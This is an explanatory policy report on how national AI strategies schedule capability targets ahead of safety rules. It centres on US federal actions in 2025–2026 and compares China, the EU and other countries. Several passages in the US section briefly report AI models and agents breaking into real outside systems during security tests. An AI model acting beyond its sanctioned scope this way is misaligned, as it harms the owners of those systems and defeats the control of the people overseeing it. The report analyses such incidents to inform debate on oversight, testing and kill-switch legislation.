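# Putting capability goals before safety rules in national AI strategies

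## What does it mean to put capability goals before safety rules?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence, by when, and which money, laws and purchases it will use to get there. It usually contains goals for growth and may also contain rules against harm. In a capability-first strategy, the government pursues the goals now and defers, weakens or blocks the rules until later. Supporters expect officials to write better rules once they have seen the technology in use. Critics expect that by then companies, workers and ministries will depend on it too heavily to accept much change. People had similar disputes over nuclear reactors and the internet, and we can check how those turned out.

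### Targets, rules and promises

A capability target is a stated national goal for AI performance, computing power, investment, market position or adoption. Examples include a goal for half of small firms to use AI by 2030 and a plan to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

A safety rule is a binding legal duty meant to prevent harm from AI, which someone has the power to enforce. A statute that funds research grants is not a safety rule, even though it may bind officials, because its purpose is not to prevent harm. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, distinguish policies that restrict activities from policies that enable them through incentives or favourable conditions. Governments mostly use enabling policies to pursue capability targets and write safety rules as restrictions. The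 two categories overlap, since regulation can also encourage investment by giving investors the predictability they want before they commit money for years.

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no law enforces. A developer that promises to test its models before release can drop the promise when its profits fall. If a ministry writes the same promise into a purchase contract, the ministry can sue the developer for breaking it, though usually nobody else can.

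A country with no AI safety rules still has laws that apply to AI. Liability law makes people pay for harm they cause, and privacy law limits what they do with personal data. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, argues that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly transforms activities that already fall within a jurisdiction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, is more sceptical of new statutes, arguing that the instinct to legislate is sometimes sensible but more often goes further than is justified.

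In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) offers a way to analyse how far general law can cover new technology. She argues that new technology creates legal problems because it lets people do new things. People may want a special law that does not exist, or be unsure how an existing law applies to the new conduct. An existing law may also cover too much or too little of that conduct, or rest on a premise that no longer holds. A capability-first government puts off the special law, but judges still have to handle the other problems as cases come in. A law that fits badly also does harm. For example, *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

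### Four ways to put rules second

A national AI strategy puts capability goals before safety rules if the government starts to pursue its capability targets before anyone has a duty under the safety rules. "Before" refers here to dates, so this can be true even if ministers rank safety first in every speech.

The simplest method is for the government to start building now and schedule a bill on safety rules for a future year. The rules bind no one until parliament passes the bill, and the next parliament may have different priorities.

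A government can also delay rules until there is evidence of harm. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that public policy often requires such evidence before legislators or administrators will act, so this is close to the default even without a written strategy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes the strong temptation to wait until the technology's path is clearer, and warns that significant harms may emerge in the meantime. Much depends on whether officials say beforehand what evidence would be enough. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule or duty into force when it is met, such as twenty reported injuries or a model passing a stated test score. "We will act when the evidence warrants it" is not a trigger, because nobody can prove that the moment has come.

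Blocking restricts other lawmakers. A moratorium stops them from making or enforcing rules for a period. Preemption overrides state or local law with national law, but it does not always defer safety rules. If a national parliament replaces fifty state rules with an equally strict one of its own, companies still have the same duty. Preemption puts safety rules second when the national law removes the local ones without replacing them.

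Legislators can also pass safety rules, with penalties, but postpone the duties they impose, so no one has to comply for years.

These methods differ in what happens if no one acts. Postponed duties take effect automatically unless opponents win a vote to stop them. A moratorium with an end date also expires automatically, but this only restores the power to make rules and doesn't create any. If a government has merely planned rules for a later date, or is waiting for evidence it has not specified, inaction means no rules, and supporters must assemble a majority to get them. A trigger written into law shifts the burden of winning a vote back to opponents. What happens by default is probably a better guide to whether the rules will ever arrive than the year given in the plan.

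If safety rules come first instead, a duty applies before the activity grows, such as a requirement that a developer get a licence before selling. A government can also do both at once, for instance by paying for a new use of AI and regulating it from the same day. A settled decision never to regulate differs from deferral because the government has concluded that general law is enough, and no date or finding would bring a special rule into force. Outside observers cannot distinguish that decision from a deferral with no date or trigger.

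### One plan, sorted

Suppose that an invented country, Velland, publishes an AI strategy in March 2027. It contains the following.

| Provision | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Triple national computing power; get 60% of firms using AI | End of 2029 | Capability targets |
| Introduce a bill on AI in hiring and lending | 2031 | Rules dated later |
| Require approval of AI diagnosis tools once the national incident register holds 20 serious injuries | None | Rules that wait for evidence, with a trigger |
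| Bar provinces from making AI rules | July 2027 to July 2032 | Rules blocked |
| Oblige hospitals and developers to report serious AI incidents to the register | Law passes June 2027; duty starts January 2030 | Rules passed, duties postponed |
| Five developers promise to test models before release | March 2027 | Voluntary commitment |
| Fund AI in aircraft controls and require safety certification for it | Both from July 2027 | Both at once |
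| No special rules for AI in video games | Permanent | Settled decision never to regulate |

By the summer of 2027, Velland's ministers can truthfully announce that they have passed an AI safety law, although critics are also right that hardly anyone outside aviation will owe a duty under a safety rule when the targets fall due in 2029. Sorting the plan line by line settles that dispute and also reveals a gap that neither side mentioned and no single line shows. The trigger for diagnosis tools depends on the number of injuries in the register, but nobody has to report an injury until January 2030. The condition may well not be met before then, however many patients are harmed, and a province that notices the harm is not allowed to make its own rule. For those two and a half years, hospitals are covered only by general law.

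### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, in Collingridge's words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are known, change is costly.

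Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is slow and expensive because so much else has been built around the car, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

Most people who cite Collingridge's dilemma discuss only the problem it describes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found a mismatch between how often scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma and how deeply they engage with his arguments. Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes, and he spent much of his book on a remedy.

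Other researchers had tried to solve the dilemma with better prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people choose new technologies without knowing the possible outcomes, so they cannot calculate which choice has the best expected result. He worked instead on the other half of the problem, which was how to keep a technology changeable so that a mistake discovered late could still be fixed cheaply. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm and they can undo that harm quickly and cheaply.

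Genus and Stirling set out Collingridge's practical advice. He favoured keeping several technical options open instead of relying on one, and building many small units rather than a few huge ones. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a failure then wastes less money. From cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, he drew up warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build the supply to match, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Competition between nations, as well as between firms, makes matters worse because rivals perfect one path and stop exploring others.

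On this reading, Collingridge's advice applies to capability targets as much as to safety rules, and it doesn't fully support either camp. A target that calls for a few enormous data centres shows all his warning signs, no matter when the safety law is passed. Genus and Stirling take his views to imply that states should not lavish subsidies and tax allowances on favoured technologies. But a government that regulates first, with a rigid licensing scheme that no one can amend, also fails his test. A country that defers its rules could pass part of the test by keeping contracts short and using many suppliers.

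Someone also has to be able to make the correction. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, says this requires a route for recording evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that is open to review, and the practical power to carry out that response. An advisory panel does not meet this standard if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

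Keeping technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge admitted. Croy argues that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have decided how much correctability was worth paying for. The unforeseen mistakes may also turn out to be trivial, and when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible route can be the reasonable one. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is not very specific about "early" and "late", and suspect that his criteria, taken seriously, could put an end to new technologies.

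Croy's amendment, that ignorance comes in degrees, seems right. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the motor car. So it is enough to keep some correctable options among those under development. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that a new technology often does damage through old mechanisms that regulators already understand, such as emissions from combustion. Some harms from AI, such as leaks of personal data, are like that. But the article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes a general-purpose model.

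### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes stated the rule that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland observes that regulations often address a version of a technology that is already out of date.

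Many people conflate the pacing problem with Collingridge's dilemma. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, describes them as one issue of timing. Adam Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem. He says the dilemma puts more stress on social causes and implies that the solution is to control technologies early in their development.

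The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are different. If the legislators of 1908 could have passed any law in a day, they would have had no pacing problem, but they still would not have known to worry about exhaust fumes. With perfect foresight and a slow parliament, they would have known exactly what to do but done it late. Thierer's implied solution describes what many people who cite Collingridge want, but Collingridge himself wanted decisions that could be corrected later. Thierer's other complaint, that advocates of early action rarely supply a detailed blueprint, is harder to dismiss.

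Waiting for evidence before writing safety rules gives a government more knowledge but lengthens the lag. Acting early shortens the lag, but the rule can still go out of date. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, on the assumption that such substances were rare. Scientists later came to think that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not revise the ban until 1996.

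Bennett Moses cautions that the image of a race treats law and technology as two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. A regulator who is "behind" may have no statute, or one that is unclear or obsolete, and passing laws faster is not the obvious solution to all of these problems.

### When a late rule catches up

A safety rule that comes after capability goals can still work, but it must be binding, officials must enforce it, and it must reduce the harm without imposing too great a burden.

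Voluntary commitments fail the test even if companies keep them, because they aren't binding. A statute also fails if legislators keep postponing its duties. Evidence of enforcement means inspections, orders and fines, not the text of the law. The last part of the test is the hardest to judge. Harm can fall because people stopped using the product, so it has to be compared with the harm that would have occurred without the rule. The cost includes whatever people must spend to undo or rebuild what they built while there was no rule.

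Regulating cars after they were in wide use partly worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how people put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. Advocates of regulation often lose the first round or two, then win as the growing harm strengthens their case and engineers show that the remedy works at moderate cost. But the article calls this pattern a success only where nature can absorb the damage without sudden collapse or irreversible harm. A late rule may do nothing for the people already hurt, so any assessment has to count the harm done during the wait as well as the harm the rule later prevented.

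## How did the United States put capability first, and what followed?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump repealed Executive Order 14110, which had begun to establish a federal safety rule for frontier models. Joe Biden had signed the order in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The repeal ended this one unfinished duty on developers, but most of the order applied to federal agencies rather than companies, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

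Three days later Trump signed a new order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

### The Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its stated goal was global dominance in AI, a capability target about market position, and it listed more than 90 federal actions, many of them instructions to deregulate. Officials were to ask businesses which federal rules hindered them, then revise or repeal those rules. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, was to review investigations begun under Biden to see whether they burdened AI innovation. Agencies with AI-related funding were to consider how heavily a state regulated AI before funding projects there.

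America's AI Action Plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Collingridge argued that a technology is easier to change early on, but the plan treats the early stage as a reason to hold off on regulation.

America's AI Action Plan also addressed safety. It acknowledged that nobody understood the inner workings of frontier models well, and proposed research on how to interpret and control them. It called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also proposed requiring laboratories with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen their orders. That requirement would apply to biologists, but nothing in the plan obliged AI developers to hand over models for testing, so the government's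 evaluators depended on the companies' agreement.

### The fight over state law

With no federal rule expected, attention turned to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The bill set no federal standard to replace those laws, so it was a pure case of blocking. Senate Republicans tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband funding, then discussed shortening it to five years. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

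Two large states then passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state.

Trump moved against state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025, about a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. A president cannot override state law by himself, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify onerous ones and withhold some broadband funds from the states concerned. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that he wanted to protect innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance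 regime". The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns biased decisions, not frontier risks.

In March 2026 Trump published a framework for national AI legislation. By June the preemption proposals had shifted toward replacing state duties with federal ones. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft that took this approach, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but not state laws on their use. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still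 enforce the standards.

| | California | New York | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Describe in the framework how the developer responds |
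| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not law |

The draft's sponsors seem to have learned from California. Like California's law, the draft covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and defines a catastrophe as death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. This counts in favour of letting states legislate first, since California gave Congress an example to work from.

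The similarity between California's and New York's laws weakens the complaint about inconsistent state laws, at least for frontier models. A developer that has written a framework for California has done most of the work needed for New York. The complaint is stronger for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and discrimination, which differ much more, but the House draft would leave laws on the use of AI in place.

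Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". The draft mostly replaces local rules rather than merely removing them, but Carson's objection holds for anything Congress did not foresee. If a new danger arose in how developers build models, no state could make a rule about it until the three years ended.

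### Mythos and the order on hacking

The administration's position shifted in 2026 because of concerns about hacking. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic, an AI developer, had built a model called Mythos and tightly limited access to it because of cybersecurity fears. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both the people who defend a hospital's network and those who attack it, so it matters a good deal who gets it first. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

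Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on May 21, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the ceremony was called off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

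He signed a nearly identical text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in private on June 2. Under its central section, security agencies build a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is one. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems early.

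All of this is voluntary. Officials set the threshold in advance, but a model that crosses it triggers only an invitation. The order's firm obligations fall on federal agencies, which had 30 days to start strengthening the government's own defences.

The lobbying changed one important number, cutting the maximum period of government access from 90 days in the May draft to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry. He thought that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document anyway. That seems a fair reading of the text, though 30 days is a short time to patch the software of rural hospitals and local utilities.

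Under the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Many people took this as a ban on licensing, but it only stops officials from using the section to create a licence. They keep every power they have under other laws.

In the fact sheet, the White House contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and argues that the government should be a partner to private companies because they lead the world in AI. King & Spalding's client alert *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, called its voluntary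 character a "fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain wider control over AI.

### Ten days later

An example of Thierer's point soon followed. In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos 5 model, to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff and those living in the United States. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone.

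The department had relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to stop sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a question into its model and gets an answer. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The Associated Press called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. In comments republished in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer complained that "politically unfavored actors" could now have to pull models off the world market late on a Friday. He concluded that the government's vetting of models was "not voluntary at all".

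The episode shows that federal officials could act within days and bind a developer when they thought the danger great enough, so the government had not stood back entirely. But they acted through a secret letter about who may use a model, and it set no testing or security standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand or that its competitors could follow afterwards. People who favour waiting to set rules often say that it keeps the government flexible. It did here, but the company and its customers got no warning, and a licensing scheme with known criteria would probably have been easier on both.

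### From secret tests to self-policing

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, and they roughly met the deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on September 10.

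Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because developers could train a model to pass published tests. That reason doesn't apply to the start date, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the framework is in use.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the framework arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies' systems. Trump had already ordered it in June, and the breaches had more influence on what came after it. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier development, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him.

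Trump responded on September 29 by signing a one-page accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a committee of each board of directors to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so this report classes it as a voluntary commitment.

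The signatories wrote that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. They didn't set a date or name an incident or finding that would trigger legislation. A future government could therefore read the sentence as a promise to legislate or as permission never to do so.

Trump gave his reasons the same day. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, and he described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. He also pointed to economic growth from the companies' investment. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as balanced because companies need room to improve both the safety and the abilities of their models. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should trust self-policing so much after the hacking incidents, and he expected the consequences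 of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Even the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report from that day that is relevant to Jia's doubt. The newspaper found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls only help if executives heed them. A board committee and an outside auditor are sensible remedies for executives who don't, but the companies choose their own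 auditors, and no regulator can act on what the auditors find.

The accord became more specific on December 3, when the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will be able to see which companies miss the deadlines, but those companies will face no legal penalty.

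The government's own testers have become somewhat less independent of politics. The Commerce Department's centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). If Congress ever codifies the accord, it will need evaluators that both companies and critics trust.

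### Bills without votes

Congress has not passed a safety rule for frontier models, although senators from both parties have tried. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in mid-September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

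Other senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which requires no debate or recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, sought consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On September 29, the day of the accord, Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would reportedly make safety reviews mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. This account of Warner's attempt comes from his office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

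Nobody counted how many senators opposed either bill, so it is unclear whether most did. A bill can survive an objection if the majority leader gives it floor time and, usually, 60 senators vote to end debate, but neither bill got that far.

Cruz also chairs the committee that would handle a broader bill, and he led the Senate effort for the moratorium in 2025. He had been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but both senators told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee work would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In October, Democrats added a Senate framework on catastrophic risks and a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers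 (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Following the election, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

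### Who owes a duty now

As of early December 2026, no federal law written for frontier models requires a developer to test a model before release, report an incident or wait for approval. Fear of hacking led to the June order, and the summer's breaches and warnings helped bring about the accord. These steps were a real change from the repeal of January 2025, but both relied on promises. The only binding order officials gave a developer about its models concerned foreigners' access to them.

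General law fills some of the gap. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main hacking statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits poorly when a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's system during a test that the company meant to keep in the laboratory. Bennett Moses describes this kind of mismatch, in which an existing law covers too little of the new conduct.

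The binding duties on frontier developers come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's duties begin in January 2027. If the Senate had kept the ten-year moratorium, neither state could have enforced its duties before 2035.

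## How do other countries order capability targets and rules?

The hacking incidents that led to Trump's accord with the AI companies also worried other governments. Some already had laws they could use, while others had little more than an adoption target. The table compares eight countries and the European Union as of early December 2026. It leaves out general law and the older safety regimes for cars, aircraft and medical devices, which often cover AI inside those products.

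| Country | Main capability target | First binding AI safety rule | Form of deferral | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | World leadership by 2030; over 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030 | Labels on deepfakes in online video, January 2020 | No date for a general AI law | Rules on algorithms (2022), generative AI (2023) and labelling (2025) |
| European Union | 75% of firms using AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030 | Bans on certain uses, February 2025 | Postponement of high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 | Enforcement against model developers from August 2026 |
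| Japan | Easiest country in which to develop and use AI; no date | None | Guidance in place of rules | Second national plan, July 2026 |
| Australia | More data centres and wider AI use; no single figure | Industry codes on chatbots and children, March 2026 | Retreat from mandatory guardrails, December 2025 | Plans for tougher rules after the Medicare breach |
| South Korea | Place among the top three AI powers by 2027 | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | No fines for at least a year | Law in force, fines still to come |
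| United Kingdom | Twentyfold rise in public AI computing power by 2030 | None for frontier models | Promise of a bill, without a date | No bill in 2024 or 2025 |
| Canada | 60% adoption by 2034 | None | Lapse of an earlier bill, January 2025 | New strategy, June 2026 |
| India | At least 10,000 AI chips for public use, over five years from 2024 | Labels on synthetic media, February 2026 | Guidelines first, law only if gaps appear | Labelling rule within months of the guidelines |
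| Israel | Secure place in the global AI race; no date | None | Light regulation | Same approach in August 2026 |

Almost every government compared here set capability targets before it adopted AI rules. A minister can start pursuing a target the day it is announced, but a law takes years to draft. Even the EU adopted its 2030 target in 2022, two years before its AI law. The order of dates is therefore less informative than whether an enforceable duty will exist by the target date, and whether creating it requires another vote.

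### China: dated goals for both

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within weeks. The plan had three steps, each pairing industrial goals with legal ones. Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy* summarises the steps, and ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* and OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* give the output figures.

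| Year | Capability goal | Legal goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with leading countries; core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan | Ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs; core industry worth 400 billion yuan | First laws and regulations, ethical norms and security assessments |
| 2030 | World's primary centre of AI innovation; industry worth 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

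The legal goals are much vaguer than the economic ones, which are set in yuan. Nobody can say how many regulations "some areas" calls for, and the National Law Review describes the 2025 goal as only to begin establishing AI laws. Still, few industrial plans set any date for their legal goals, and China roughly met its first two.

China regulated AI through agency rules. A rule on online video required labels on deepfakes from January 2020. Rules for recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next clip on a video app, took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must register influential algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, then rules on generative AI services in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.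 A company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content.

China's generative AI rules are partly censorship. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the security assessment serves the same purpose. But the duties to label fakes, protect minors and handle personal data properly would count as safety rules in any country.

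The regulator also gave developers more freedom to build capable models. Its first draft of the generative AI rules would have required them to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Under the final version, they must take effective measures to improve the data, and models that a company does not offer to the public in China are exempt. A Chinese laboratory could therefore lose control of an agent during an internal test without breaking these rules, although general hacking law might still apply.

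A general AI law has made less progress. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. Without such a law, agencies can amend their rules quickly, a flexibility Collingridge would have favored. But no single statute sets duties for frontier models or makes a particular agency responsible for them.

Meanwhile, China's targets grew. In August 2025 the State Council issued a guideline for its "AI Plus" initiative. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) describes the initiative as a push to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that the guideline targets more than 70% penetration for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" by 2027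 and more than 90% by 2030. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the measure as an "adoption rate". The measure is loose under either name, because China could reach 90% without any factory changing how it works if phones with built-in assistants count.

Chinese officials present development and security as balanced. In July 2026 several departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation that covers computing power, wider use, standards and security governance. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said in Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) that the plan balances security and development. But it is mostly about work with other countries, so it does little to settle what Chinese developers must do at home. i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026) mentions reports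 that Beijing is considering limits on travel by AI experts and on foreign access to its best models. Those measures would protect China's lead but do little for people whom a model might harm.

### The European Union: rules first, then a postponement

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It bans a few uses outright, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and requires the most paperwork for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone software, such as programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers, and systems built into products like medical devices, lifts and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment.

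The EU postponed those high-risk duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay in November 2025 in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament backed the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

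| Part of the Act | Original start | Start as finally adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Same |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforceable a year later | Same |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Same |
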